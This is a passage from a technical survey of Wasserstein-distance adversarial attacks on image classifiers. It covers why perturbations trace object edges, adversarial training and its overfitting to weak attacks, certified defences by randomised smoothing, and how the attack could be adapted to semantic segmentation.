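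Testing whether a perturbation changes what the model uses requires measuring the model's sensitivity. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) divides images into regions and correlates the size of the perturbation in each region with a score for the model's sensitivity to that region. It covers 5,000 adversarial examples from ImageNet, made with four attacks on two networks. The correlation was weakest for the attack that steps by the sign of the gradient, which changes every pixel, and strongest for the sparsest attack. If Wasserstein attacks behave the same way, the scattered pixels changed by the exact attack match the model's sensitivity more closely than the outlines produced by the 2019 Wasserstein attack, which also steps by sign.

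A more direct approach is to remove part of the perturbation and see whether the attack still works. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) used object masks to delete the changes that a one-step gradient attack had made to the background. The networks became more robust, so the background changes had evidently contributed to the attack. But deleting any part of a perturbation weakens it, so the fair comparison is with deleting an equally large part from the object.

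Resetting pixels one at a time in a Wasserstein attack would create or destroy mass. The experimenter should instead cancel whole moves in the transport plan, leaving the mass at the pixel it came from. This conserves mass and can only lower the transport cost, so the image stays within the Wasserstein radius. Some pixels may end up too bright because mass that would have left them now stays. The experimenter would then have to cancel the moves into those pixels as well.

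## Other reasons a perturbation can trace an object

The distance that limits an attack only partly determines which pixels change. The attacker also follows the gradient of a particular network, and may search only among images of a certain kind, such as those a generative model can produce. Either the gradient or the restricted search can introduce outlines into a perturbation, even without the blur from entropic regularisation.

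### Gradients of adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training can make a network's loss gradient line up with edges and other features that a person would notice. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* by plotting the gradient at every pixel for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks showed these features with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. They also ran L-2 attacks that allowed far larger perturbations than those used in training. The attacks produced noisy versions of the original image on ordinary networks, but on adversarially trained networks they produced images that often looked like another class.

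Their explanation is that robust training removes features that people ignore anyway. In a simplified example, each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the mean of all 10,000 weak features predicts the label more than 99% of the time. But an L-infinity attacker who may change every feature by up to 0.08 can shift each weak feature's average to −0.04 times the label, which reduces accuracy to below 1%. Training against this attacker yields a classifier that uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so robust training changes the gradient from 10,000 small entries to a single large one.

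Sharp edges are natural candidates for the strong feature in a photograph. A step in brightness from 0.2 to 0.8 remains if every pixel changes by 8/255, but a texture with an amplitude of 8/255 can disappear.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured how closely loss gradients align with image edges. They trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet in four ways. Across 10,000 images, they correlated the size of the loss gradient at each pixel with the edge strength there, both on a logarithmic scale.

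| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under L-infinity attack at 4/255 | Correlation of gradient with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | −0.44 |
| adversarial | 77.2% | 56.2% | +0.57 |
| penalty on the size of the gradient | 77.8% | 51.6% | +0.57 |
| gradient pushed towards image edges | 76.8% | 35.0% | +0.39 |

The ordinary network's gradient is stronger in flat regions than at edges. L-infinity perturbations of the robust networks also resembled the image, though less than the gradients did, presumably because an L-infinity step uses only the gradient's sign. The correlation is based on an edge map, so it does not distinguish the object's outline from other edges.

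In the last row of the table, pushing the gradient towards edges made the network more robust, which is evidence that the link also runs in the other direction. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) had already found that training for human-aligned gradients increases robustness, in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*

A Wasserstein attack depends on differences in gradient between nearby pixels, so an exact attack on an ordinary network should often perturb flat regions, where the gradient is strong and noisy. On a robust network, it should perturb edges. Wong and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 pictures with an ordinary network, so robust gradients can't explain the outlines in them.

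### Why robust gradients settle on edges

The linear calculation for an L-infinity attack provides part of the explanation. The best change of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, so training against it resembles adding that sum to the loss. A penalty on a sum of absolute values tends to push small entries to exactly zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Their result applies to two-layer networks trained with a variant of adversarial training, in the limit where the network and the training set grow without bound and the budget shrinks to zero. In that limit, training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average of $\sum_i|g_i|$ plus a measure of complexity.

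In their experiments, L-infinity training made gradients sparser and L-2 training did not, as the theory implies. But the few large entries in a sparse gradient could be anywhere in the image, so sparsity does not explain why a perturbation would trace an object's edges.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes a reason for where the perturbation falls. Any small change to a photograph can be split into a part that keeps it realistic and a part that does not. A penalty on the gradient reduces the network's sensitivity to both. Sensitivity to unrealistic changes disappears first, because losing it does not make the network worse at classifying real images, whereas losing sensitivity to realistic changes does. The remaining gradient points towards realistic changes.

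They tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks with increasingly strong robustness terms. Sensitivity to unrealistic changes fell steadily. Sensitivity to realistic changes stayed roughly constant at first, and when it began to fall, accuracy fell steeply with it. They also compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned which changes make a noisy image more realistic. The gradients were most similar at intermediate strengths, so more robustness does not always mean better-aligned gradients. The researchers acknowledge having no rigorous proof that robust training works this way.

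Their theory also explains why an aligned gradient may include the background. An ideal classifier ignores any part of the image that carries no information about the class. But when there are many varied classes, the background usually carries some of that information, so even the ideal classifier's gradient covers it.

Methods other than adversarial training can also produce the alignment. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the image. The alignment also extends beyond everyday objects. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct faces from a trained model, reports that the gradients of adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose, mouth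 and contours of the face.

A network can have gradients that look right near real photographs and still classify images differently from people. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined 18 networks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and found that even the most robust ones confidently assign vastly more images to a class than a person would.

Hu and colleagues open their paper with a Wasserstein perturbation of an ImageNet photograph and comment that it looks different from an L-p perturbation. According to the caption, other researchers had made the attacked network robust to L-2 changes. Any outlines in the picture could therefore come from the network's gradient instead of the Wasserstein budget. Hu and colleagues' large steps should keep the blur from regularisation weak, so the network is the more likely source.

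### Networks trained with an optimal-transport loss

Training with a loss function based on optimal transport can also make gradients follow objects. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) studied networks whose outputs for any two inputs differ by no more than the straight-line (L2) distance between those inputs. For two classes, the training widens the gap between the average outputs on each class and penalises images on the wrong side of the decision boundary or too close to it. Without the penalty, the widest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance between the classes. This is the older use of the distance, which compares distributions of whole images.

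Suppose the best transport plan pairs a photograph of a cat with one of a dog at a distance of 10. The outputs for the two can differ by at most 10, and they differ by that much only if the output changes at the full rate of 1 along the whole straight line between them. The gradient at the cat must therefore lie along that line. Serrurier and colleagues prove this for the optimal network $f$. They also prove that if the classes are far enough apart, the nearest adversarial example to an image $x$ is

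$$x-f(x)\,\nabla f(x).$$

The best L-2 perturbation is then simply the gradient, multiplied by a number.

In a comparison of more than 100 networks on ImageNet, these gradients best matched the image regions that people consider important, even compared with those of a network trained specifically to match these regions. The constraint reduced accuracy from 75% to 67%, or to 70% with twice as many parameters. With 1,000 classes, the gradients showed how to turn one class into another less clearly than on simpler tasks. If the theory holds approximately on ImageNet, an L-2 attack on such a network should change the parts that people use to recognise the object. A paper could truthfully describe the result as involving a Wasserstein distance, although the attack's budget doesn't measure the movement of pixel mass.

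### Searching through a decoder

The 2021 attack in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* restricts the images the attacker can reach by adding the perturbation between two layers of a decoder, the part of a generative network that turns a short code into an image, layer by layer. The attack looks for the misclassified image closest to the original, in either L-2 distance or a regularised Wasserstein distance. The table compares both versions with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which changes pixels directly and minimises the L-2 distance. The figures are averages over 90 generated MNIST digits.

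| Attack | Ordinary network, L-2 | Ordinary network, Wasserstein | Robust network, L-2 | Robust network, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pixels, minimising L-2 | 7.85 | 1.77 | 17.36 | 0.78 |
| decoder, minimising L-2 | 15.28 | 1.49 | 22.78 | 2.48 |
| decoder, minimising Wasserstein | 20.87 | 0.08 | 24.68 | 0.19 |

Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class needed larger changes but ranked in the same order. The units are unclear because one of the average L-2 distances for those attacks, 29.75, exceeds the maximum for a 28 by 28 image with pixels between 0 and 1, but the ranking within each column is still informative.

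On the ordinary network, the two decoder attacks differed by a factor of almost 19 in Wasserstein distance, yet both concentrated their changes near the digit's edges. The Wasserstein version differed mainly in leaving fewer grey marks around the digit. The pixel attack, by contrast, spread its changes almost evenly over the image.

On the robust network, the same pixel attack's changes moved towards the digit's edges. The L-2 distance more than doubled, but the Wasserstein distance fell by more than half, as expected if mass no longer had to move far into the background. This is a rare case in which measurements support what the pictures seem to show. The two networks also had different architectures, so robust training may not be the only reason for the difference.

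The Wasserstein version needed too much memory for ImageNet, but the L-2 version still produced silhouettes of animals there, with strong changes around the outlines, eyes and nose. In one example, perturbing the decoder at its third layer instead of an earlier one replaced the silhouette with something close to pixel noise. The classifier and the distance had not changed, so the silhouette must have come from the search space. The photographs were few and hand-picked, but most pictures of perturbations come without such a controlled comparison.

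### Fine detail and smooth displacement

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that steers its changes into fine detail. The attack makes the network's internal features for the altered image less like the original's and more like those of a very different image. It also penalises any change to a coarse copy of the picture, made with a Haar wavelet, which in effect replaces each 2 by 2 block of pixels with its average.

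A change that avoids the penalty completely must leave every block's average unchanged, so whatever one pixel gains, the other three pixels in its block must lose in total. A transport plan can produce this change by moving mass only within blocks, and by at most 1.41 pixels. A perturbation can therefore have a small Wasserstein distance even though the attacker never computed that distance.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the average change to the coarse copy from 0.07 to 0.03, while the success rate stayed above 99.9%. The average change for an L-infinity PGD attack was 0.34. Luo and colleagues observe that the changes appear mostly on object edges. The penalty alone can't explain this, because a fine checkerboard added to a clear sky would also leave every block average unchanged. In their pictures, the changes were concentrated on objects even without the penalty, so the network or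 the feature-based objective must contribute.

Displacing pixels ties a perturbation to edges much more strictly. In the attack of Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, each pixel $p$ of the new image has a displacement $(\Delta u_p,\Delta v_p)$ and copies the brightness at the displaced position in the original. If that position falls between pixels, the attack takes a weighted average of the nearest four. To keep the displacements smooth, it penalises differences between neighbours $p$ and $q$:

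$$\sum_p\sum_{q\in\mathcal N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}.$$

This fooled three MNIST networks on at least 99.95% of images and two CIFAR-10 networks on about 99%.

Copying a pixel's value from a nearby position changes nothing in an evenly coloured region, but at an edge between brightness 0.2 and 0.8, a displacement of a tenth of a pixel can change the value by 0.06. A perturbation made this way therefore follows edges regardless of the network's gradient, though it need not deform the whole object. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that such attacks tended to rearrange pixels locally in a few regions, however heavily the researchers weighted the smoothness penalty.

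A transport plan has far more freedom than a flow field, because it can split one pixel's mass and send mass from neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. It can produce a checkerboard on an evenly grey wall, which no flow field can change.

The transport plan is stricter in that it conserves mass. In a flow field, two pixels can copy the same white pixel, turning the row (0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1). The two budgets also treat large movements differently. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel adds nothing to the smoothness penalty, since all the displacements are equal, but gives a Wasserstein distance of 1.

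### Separating the distance from the network

An experimenter could separate these causes by changing one at a time. They would run the same exact Wasserstein attack on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, using the same architecture and photographs, and then run L-2 and L-infinity attacks on both. All the attacks would change pixels directly, so that no decoder or flow field adds edges.

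If the distance causes the outlines, Wasserstein perturbations should overlap with object boundaries more than L-2 perturbations do, on both networks. If the network causes them, the overlap should be higher on the robust network for every distance. Both effects may occur, and each overlap score must still be compared with the control that uses gradients unrelated to the image.

The budget also matters, because a robust network takes a larger budget to fool, and a larger Wasserstein budget changes more pixels for any network. The ordinary network therefore needs two tests, one at the robust network's budget and one at the smaller budget that reduces its accuracy by the same proportion as the robust network's.

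Parts of this comparison have been done. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked ordinary and robust networks with the same L-infinity budget, and the decoder study did much the same with an L-2 pixel attack, but both judged the shape of the perturbations by eye. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent comparison for an exact Wasserstein attack. The ImageNet networks that Lunk and colleagues used would suit it, because they share one architecture and were trained with different L-infinity budgets. Testing the whole series would be better than testing one robust network, since the results of Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the overlap could peak at a moderate training budget and then decline.

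## Training and certifying classifiers against Wasserstein perturbations

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool with known attacks, while a certificate proves that no attack within a given radius can change its prediction. Researchers have tried both against Wasserstein perturbations. Adversarial training looked successful in 2019, but the trained classifiers proved much less robust to the stronger attacks of 2020.

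In adversarial training, the program first attacks the current network on each training image, then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the attacked image instead of the original. The attack has to run for every image in every pass through the training set, so it needs to be fast. Wong and colleagues used projected Sinkhorn with at most 50 steps per image, far fewer than in their tests.

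They also let the radius grow during each attack. On CIFAR-10 it starts at 0.01 and increases by 50% every five steps, until the attack fools the network or the radius reaches about 0.38. On MNIST it runs from 0.1 to 2.1. They did this to avoid a "robustness cliff", where a network trained at one fixed radius fails against a slightly larger one.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network kept 76% accuracy at a radius of 0.1, where an ordinary network kept 3%. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.7% to 80.7%, and the attack seemed to lower it by less than five points more.

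With larger steps along the gradient, Hu and colleagues cut the same network's accuracy to 20% at a radius of just under 0.1. They sum over colour channels, so this radius is only about a third as large on the 2019 scale. Their figures imply an accuracy below 10% at a radius of 0.1 on that scale.

### Overfitting to a weak attack

Wu and colleagues trained networks against their Frank-Wolfe attack at a fixed radius of 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of ordinary networks and those Wong and colleagues released, at a radius of 0.005 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

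| Network | No attack | 2019 attack | PGD with exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8 | 85.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on the 2019 attack | 81.7 | 81.5 | 42.2 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Frank-Wolfe | 82.6 | 81.8 | 56.8 | 62.6 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.9 | 96.5 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| MNIST, trained on the 2019 attack | 97.3 | 95.0 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| MNIST, trained on Frank-Wolfe | 95.8 | 94.9 | 92.6 | 92.5 |

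On CIFAR-10, the 2019 training helped, though at a twentieth of the radius that Wong and colleagues reported. Frank-Wolfe training raised accuracy under the most damaging attack from 41.2% to 56.8%. On MNIST, the 2019 training made the network far easier to fool than an ordinary one. The 2019 attack does not reveal this, because all three MNIST networks score about 95% against it. The network trained with Frank-Wolfe kept 59.7% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but training collapsed when Wu and colleagues tried it at 0.4 or 0.5.

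The network trained against the 2019 attack overfits to it, resisting that attack but doing badly against others. On digits, the attack typically uses less than a quarter of its budget and spreads the change over many pixels, so the network never learns to cope with a few large changes. Hu and colleagues compare this to "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained against a single large gradient step resists that step but not several smaller ones. They found that at large radii the 2019 network did better than their own hardened network against the 2019 attack but worse against the stronger one. Using a bigger network did not close the gap.

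Even the stronger attack of Hu and colleagues may make the 2019 MNIST network look more robust than it is. Interpolating between their results gives an accuracy of about 52% at a radius of 0.1, while the attack with exact projection reduces accuracy to 1.1%. The two attacks seemed about equally strong on ordinary MNIST networks. Hu and colleagues still use a regularised projection, so the network may have learned during training to resist something that all regularised attacks have in common.

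Frank-Wolfe training shows a milder form of the problem. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way keeps 62.6% accuracy against the Frank-Wolfe attack but 56.8% against the exact projection attack. On each of the other two CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under the two attacks differs by less than a point.

The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues also needs another test. Its accuracy under their attack was 52% at a radius of 100 (multiplied by the pixel count), fell to 43% at 200, and stayed there up to 1,600. The attack probably got stuck, because a ball eight times as wide contains vastly more images, and some of them would likely fool the network on further photographs. On MNIST, accuracy fell steadily over the same range, from 81% to 1%.

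### Whether L-infinity robustness carries over

Wong and colleagues also attacked networks that earlier work had made provably robust to small L-infinity changes. The CIFAR-10 network, whose guarantee covered changes up to 2/255, dropped only from 66% accuracy on unaltered images to 61% at a Wasserstein radius of 0.1. The MNIST network, whose guarantee covered changes up to 0.1, also withstood much larger Wasserstein radii than an ordinary network.

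The guarantee can't explain this, because emptying a colour value of average brightness changes it by about 128/255, 64 times the guaranteed amount. Some transfer is still plausible. Robustness to L-infinity changes requires the absolute values of the gradient's entries to have a small sum, and moving mass between two pixels raises the loss only in proportion to the difference between their entries. But a small sum can still include a few large entries, and an exact Wasserstein attack would concentrate its changes there.

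The 61% needs retesting with a stronger attack, because the same weak attack produced the 76% for the Wasserstein-trained network, and that figure fell under stronger attacks. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report accuracies for an L-infinity-robust network under their attacks, or test whether Wasserstein training protects against L-infinity changes. The L-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 network in the 2019 comparison was also smaller than the ordinary one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of robustness from that of network size.

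### Shifts, rotations and blur

Training against a Wasserstein attacker might also protect against everyday changes such as shifts and rotations, if the Wasserstein distance captures these changes better than L-p norms do. Hu and colleagues tested this with their hardened networks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, hardened | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, hardened |
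|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| shift by 5% of width | 97.8 | 91.2 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| shift by 10% | 85.8 | 82.3 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| shift by 20% | 48.3 | 49.3 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| rotation by 5° | 98.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| rotation by 10° | 97.7 | 88.7 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| rotation by 20° | 91.9 | 79.1 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| blur 3 pixels wide | 98.6 | 88.0 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| blur 5 pixels wide | 93.1 | 75.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
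| blur 7 pixels wide | 62.4 | 58.4 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

On CIFAR-10, hardening nearly doubled accuracy under the two lighter blurs and raised it by 9.3 points under the heaviest blur and 6.5 points under the largest rotation. It lowered accuracy under the shifts and the smaller rotations. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy under every change except the largest shift, where accuracy rose by one point.

Much of the loss on photographs comes from the hardened network's lower accuracy on unaltered images. Rotating photographs by 10° lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 8.2 points and the hardened network's by 3.1, so the hardened network is less sensitive to rotation, but not by enough to make up for its lower initial accuracy. On MNIST it is more sensitive, losing 13.7 points under a 20° rotation compared with 7.0 for the ordinary network.

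Training against a Wasserstein attacker likely helps on blurred photographs because it teaches the network to rely less on fine patterns, which blur removes. The attacker can change these patterns easily, since doing so takes little movement of mass. Training against an L-p attacker might have the same effect, but the test included no network trained that way.

Hu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor result. One is that the networks resist attack only within a small radius. Their MNIST network keeps 81% accuracy at a radius of 0.13 but only 14% at 1.0, the average distance of a 5% shift. A better defence might work at such distances.

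The other explanation is that the ball contains too many kinds of perturbation. Training on shifted and rotated copies of images protects well against those changes because there are few ways to shift or rotate a picture. A Wasserstein ball of the same size also contains every scrambling of pixels with the same total movement, and the network has to use some of its capacity to resist those too.

Their proposed limit on how much the movements in a transport plan may vary is meant to exclude such scramblings. With $p_i$ for the position of pixel $i$ and a total mass of 1, the quantity to limit is the variance

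$$V(\Pi)=\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,\|p_j-p_i\|^2-\Big\|\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,(p_j-p_i)\Big\|^2 .$$

If all the mass moves one pixel to the right, or all of it moves one pixel to the left, the variance is 1 − 1 = 0. The average of these two plans sends half of every pixel's mass each way, and its variance is 1 − 0 = 1. The average of two allowed plans can therefore be forbidden, so the set of allowed plans is not convex. Frank-Wolfe averages plans at each step, so any step could leave the set. The fast projections also assume a convex set.

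Another drawback of the formula is that a limit on $V$ would permit shifts but treat rotation like scrambling. When a picture rotates about its centre, opposite sides move in opposite directions, so the average movement is close to zero and the variance is as large as for a scrambling with movements of the same lengths. To recognise a rotation as smooth, the rule would have to compare neighbouring pixels, as Xiao and colleagues do for displacements.

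Hu and colleagues also suggest filtering fine detail out of the gradient, but this changes only how the attacker searches. The Wasserstein ball still contains all the scrambled images, and another attacker could find them.

### Why interval bounds fail

Many certificates for L-p attacks start from an interval for each pixel. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, every pixel lies within 8/255 of its original value. The certifier uses these intervals to bound the input to each unit in the next layer, and continues through the network to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for any other, no attack within that radius can succeed.

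Wong and colleagues point out that these intervals are almost uninformative for a Wasserstein ball. In a digit with the mass of 100 white pixels, a radius of 0.01 lets the attacker empty any one white pixel into a black neighbour. Every such pixel therefore gets an interval from 0 to 1. The attacker can do this only once, but the intervals bound each pixel separately, so the certifier must also allow for an image in which all 100 pixels are black. A unit that averages those 100 pixels can fall no lower than 0.99, but the intervals allow it to reach 0.

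The problem is worse for photographs. A CIFAR-10 image of average brightness holds 1,536 units of mass, so a radius of 0.0003 is enough to move half a unit to an adjacent pixel. Moving that much can change a typical value to black or to full brightness.

Some certificates require the largest value of a linear function over the Wasserstein ball, and in 2019 Wong and colleagues derived a simplified projected Sinkhorn that computes it approximately. The obstacle is that these certificates also need ranges for the units inside the network, which they usually get from intervals.

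### Wasserstein smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the method's robustness guarantee depends only on the probabilities of the answers, so it works with any classifier. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, noisy copies of the original and altered images are hard to tell apart, so the probabilities of the answers can't change much.

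The difficulty is choosing noise that suits the Wasserstein distance. In 2019, Levine and Feizi found a four-step method for doing this, which gave the first certificate for this threat model.

1. Describe any change to an image by the net flow of mass $\delta$ between each pair of adjacent pixels. A pixel's new value is its old value, plus what flows in, minus what flows out. On a grid, many flows produce the same image, since mass can circulate around a square of four pixels without changing anything. With city-block distances, the Wasserstein distance equals the smallest L-1 norm $\|\delta\|_1$ among them.
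2. Add independent noise to every flow, instead of to every pixel. The noise has a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to $e^{-\sqrt2|t|/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Total brightness stays the same, though some pixels may go below zero.
3. Classify the noisy images and estimate the share $p$ that receive the most common label. Levine and Feizi use 1,000 samples to pick the label and 10,000 more to find a value that $p$ exceeds with 95% confidence.
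4. Convert $p$ into a radius.

The last step rests on a property of Laplace noise. An attack at city-block distance $\rho$ shifts the centres of the noise by a total of $\rho$, which changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}$. In the worst case, the winning label's share falls by this factor while the share of all other labels rises by it. The winner is safe as long as $p\ge e^{2\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}(1-p)$. Solving for $\rho$, and dividing by $\sqrt2$ to allow for straight-line distances, gives the certified radius

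$$\rho=\frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\sigma=0.01$ and 99% of the votes, the radius is 0.0115. More noise increases the first factor but makes the images harder to classify, which lowers $p$. The best setting is in between:

| Dataset | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without attack | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 |
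| MNIST | 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 87.0% | 0.000101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.000223 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 61.7% | 0.000127 |

These radii are tiny. In a digit with the mass of 100 white pixels, a radius of 0.0132 allows the mass of 1.3 white pixels to move to adjacent pixels. In an average CIFAR-10 photograph, a radius of 0.000223 is too small to move all the mass of one colour value of average brightness to an adjacent pixel. The smallest radius at which Wu and colleagues attacked such photographs was more than four times as large.

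At the lowest noise level, $\sigma=0.005$, the number of samples also limits the result. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the formula gives a radius of at most 0.0101, which is the median in the table, so at least half of the digits must have received unanimous votes. Ten times as many samples would raise this limit by only about 0.003, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of samples.

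Ordinary pixel noise can also give a certificate. Moving mass by one pixel lowers one value and raises another by the same amount, so the L-1 change is at most twice the Wasserstein distance, and an existing L-1 guarantee applies. Pixel noise achieved a best median certified radius of 0.0062 on MNIST, less than half that of flow noise. The formulas account for only a factor of 1.41 in this difference. The rest arises because the network classifies images with flow noise more accurately than images with pixel noise.

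Levine and Feizi explain why by considering the total brightness of a square patch $k$ pixels wide. Independent pixel noise gives this total a variance of $k^2\sigma^2$. Flows inside the patch only rearrange its brightness, so flow noise changes the total only through the $4k$ flows across the patch's edge, which give a variance of $4k\sigma^2$. For a patch 12 pixels wide, the variance under flow noise is a third of that under pixel noise. For patches narrower than four pixels, flow noise produces the larger variance, so its advantage depends on the network using broad features, such as whether a stroke passes through some region of a digit.

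Levine and Feizi also ran the 2019 attack on their smoothed classifiers. On MNIST, smoothing resisted the attack better than any other defence at small radii, but adversarial training did best at large ones. On CIFAR-10, smoothing did better than an ordinary network but not better than adversarial training. The median radius at which the attack succeeded on MNIST was about a hundred times the median certified radius. The attack's weakness must explain some of that gap, since it needed more than three times the radius of Hu and colleagues' attack to fool an ordinary MNIST network. The certificate is the only 2019 defence result that the stronger attacks could not overturn, because it holds against any attack.

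### Later certificates and defences

Wegel and colleagues used the same flows to avoid the problem with intervals. The new image is a linear function of the flows plus a fixed reference image, so this calculation can be merged into the network's first layer. The merged network takes flows as its input, and any certifier that handles L-1 balls can be applied to it. They used a certifier that bounds the network's outputs by linear functions of the input, which keeps the shared budget in the calculation.

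On a three-layer MNIST network, the certified robustness was about four times that of a smoothed classifier with similar accuracy. Excluding flows that would make a pixel negative can increase the radius further, by a factor of 1.6 in an example with a linear classifier. However, these bounds loosen quickly as a network gets deeper, while smoothing doesn't depend on depth. Wegel and colleagues don't claim that their guarantees are better in general, and they tested only 100 digits when comparing reference images.

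No certificate for Wasserstein changes to single images seems to have improved on these two since 2021. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applies smoothing to time series. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses the Wasserstein distance between whole datasets and guarantees an average accuracy against an attacker who chooses which images to alter.

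Optimal transport can also be used to defend against non-Wasserstein attacks. In *Beckman Defense*, Subramanyam (2023) rotates an image by 4° each way and computes a third image that can be turned into either copy by moving little mass. This intermediate image resembles the original but suppresses adversarial noise. Subramanyam trained already robust networks on such images for one more pass through the data, and processed images the same way before classification. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by up to 10% under AutoAttack, a standard set of L-p attacks. This gain is not evidence that the networks resist Wasserstein attacks.

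## Adapting the attack to semantic segmentation

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, car or background, to every pixel of an image. Segmentation datasets include object outlines drawn by people, so they would be convenient for testing whether Wasserstein perturbations follow object boundaries. Most published attacks on these networks limit the L-infinity change to the input image, and none seems to limit the Wasserstein distance instead. The adaptation looks feasible, since all the parts it needs already exist.

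Researchers score segmentation by pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right class, and by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For a class $s$, the intersection over union is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s=\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s},$$

where $TP_s$ counts the pixels of class $s$ that the network gets right, $FP_s$ those it wrongly assigns to $s$, and $FN_s$ those it misses. The mIoU is the average over classes. If 40% of a street scene is road and a network labels everything as road, its accuracy is 40%, but with ten classes its mIoU is only 4%.

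### The objective

A Wasserstein budget concerns only the input image, so the transport plan and its conditions stay as they were for a classifier. Only the loss changes, from one number for the image to a sum over its $N$ pixels:

$$\max_{\Pi\ge 0}\ \frac1N\sum_{a=1}^{N}\omega_a\,\ell\big(f(z)_a,\,y_a\big)\quad\text{with}\quad z_j=\sum_i\Pi_{ij},$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\qquad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\delta,\qquad z_j\le 1 .$$

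Here $z$ is the altered image, $f(z)_a$ is the network's output at pixel $a$, $y_a$ is the correct class there, and $\omega_a$ is a weight, which is 1 in the simplest version. The gradient still has one entry per input value. Each entry adds up that value's effects on the loss at every output pixel, and a single backward pass computes all the entries. Exact projection and Frank-Wolfe need only this gradient from the network. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) note in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD they use, works with general objectives and constraint sets.

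However, the attacker has to change many more predictions with the same radius. At a radius of 0.005, an attack on a CIFAR-10 photograph can empty about 15 of 3,072 values to change one label. In a 2048 by 1024 photograph from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the same radius allows the attacker to empty about 31,000 of 6.3 million values, or one for every 67 pixels. The attacker wants to change the labels of all two million pixels.

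The radius also depends on resolution. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, halve the width and height of Cityscapes images before attacking them. Moving mass one pixel then covers twice the distance in the scene, so a radius of 0.005 on the smaller image corresponds to 0.01 on the original.

### Memory and running time

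With 5 by 5 windows, a transport plan for a full Cityscapes image has 2048 × 1024 × 3 × 25 entries, or about 157 million. At four bytes each in single precision, they take up 629 megabytes. Projected gradient descent also needs the plan after the gradient step and a working copy, which brings the total to roughly two gigabytes. Without the windows, the plan alone would need about 53 terabytes.

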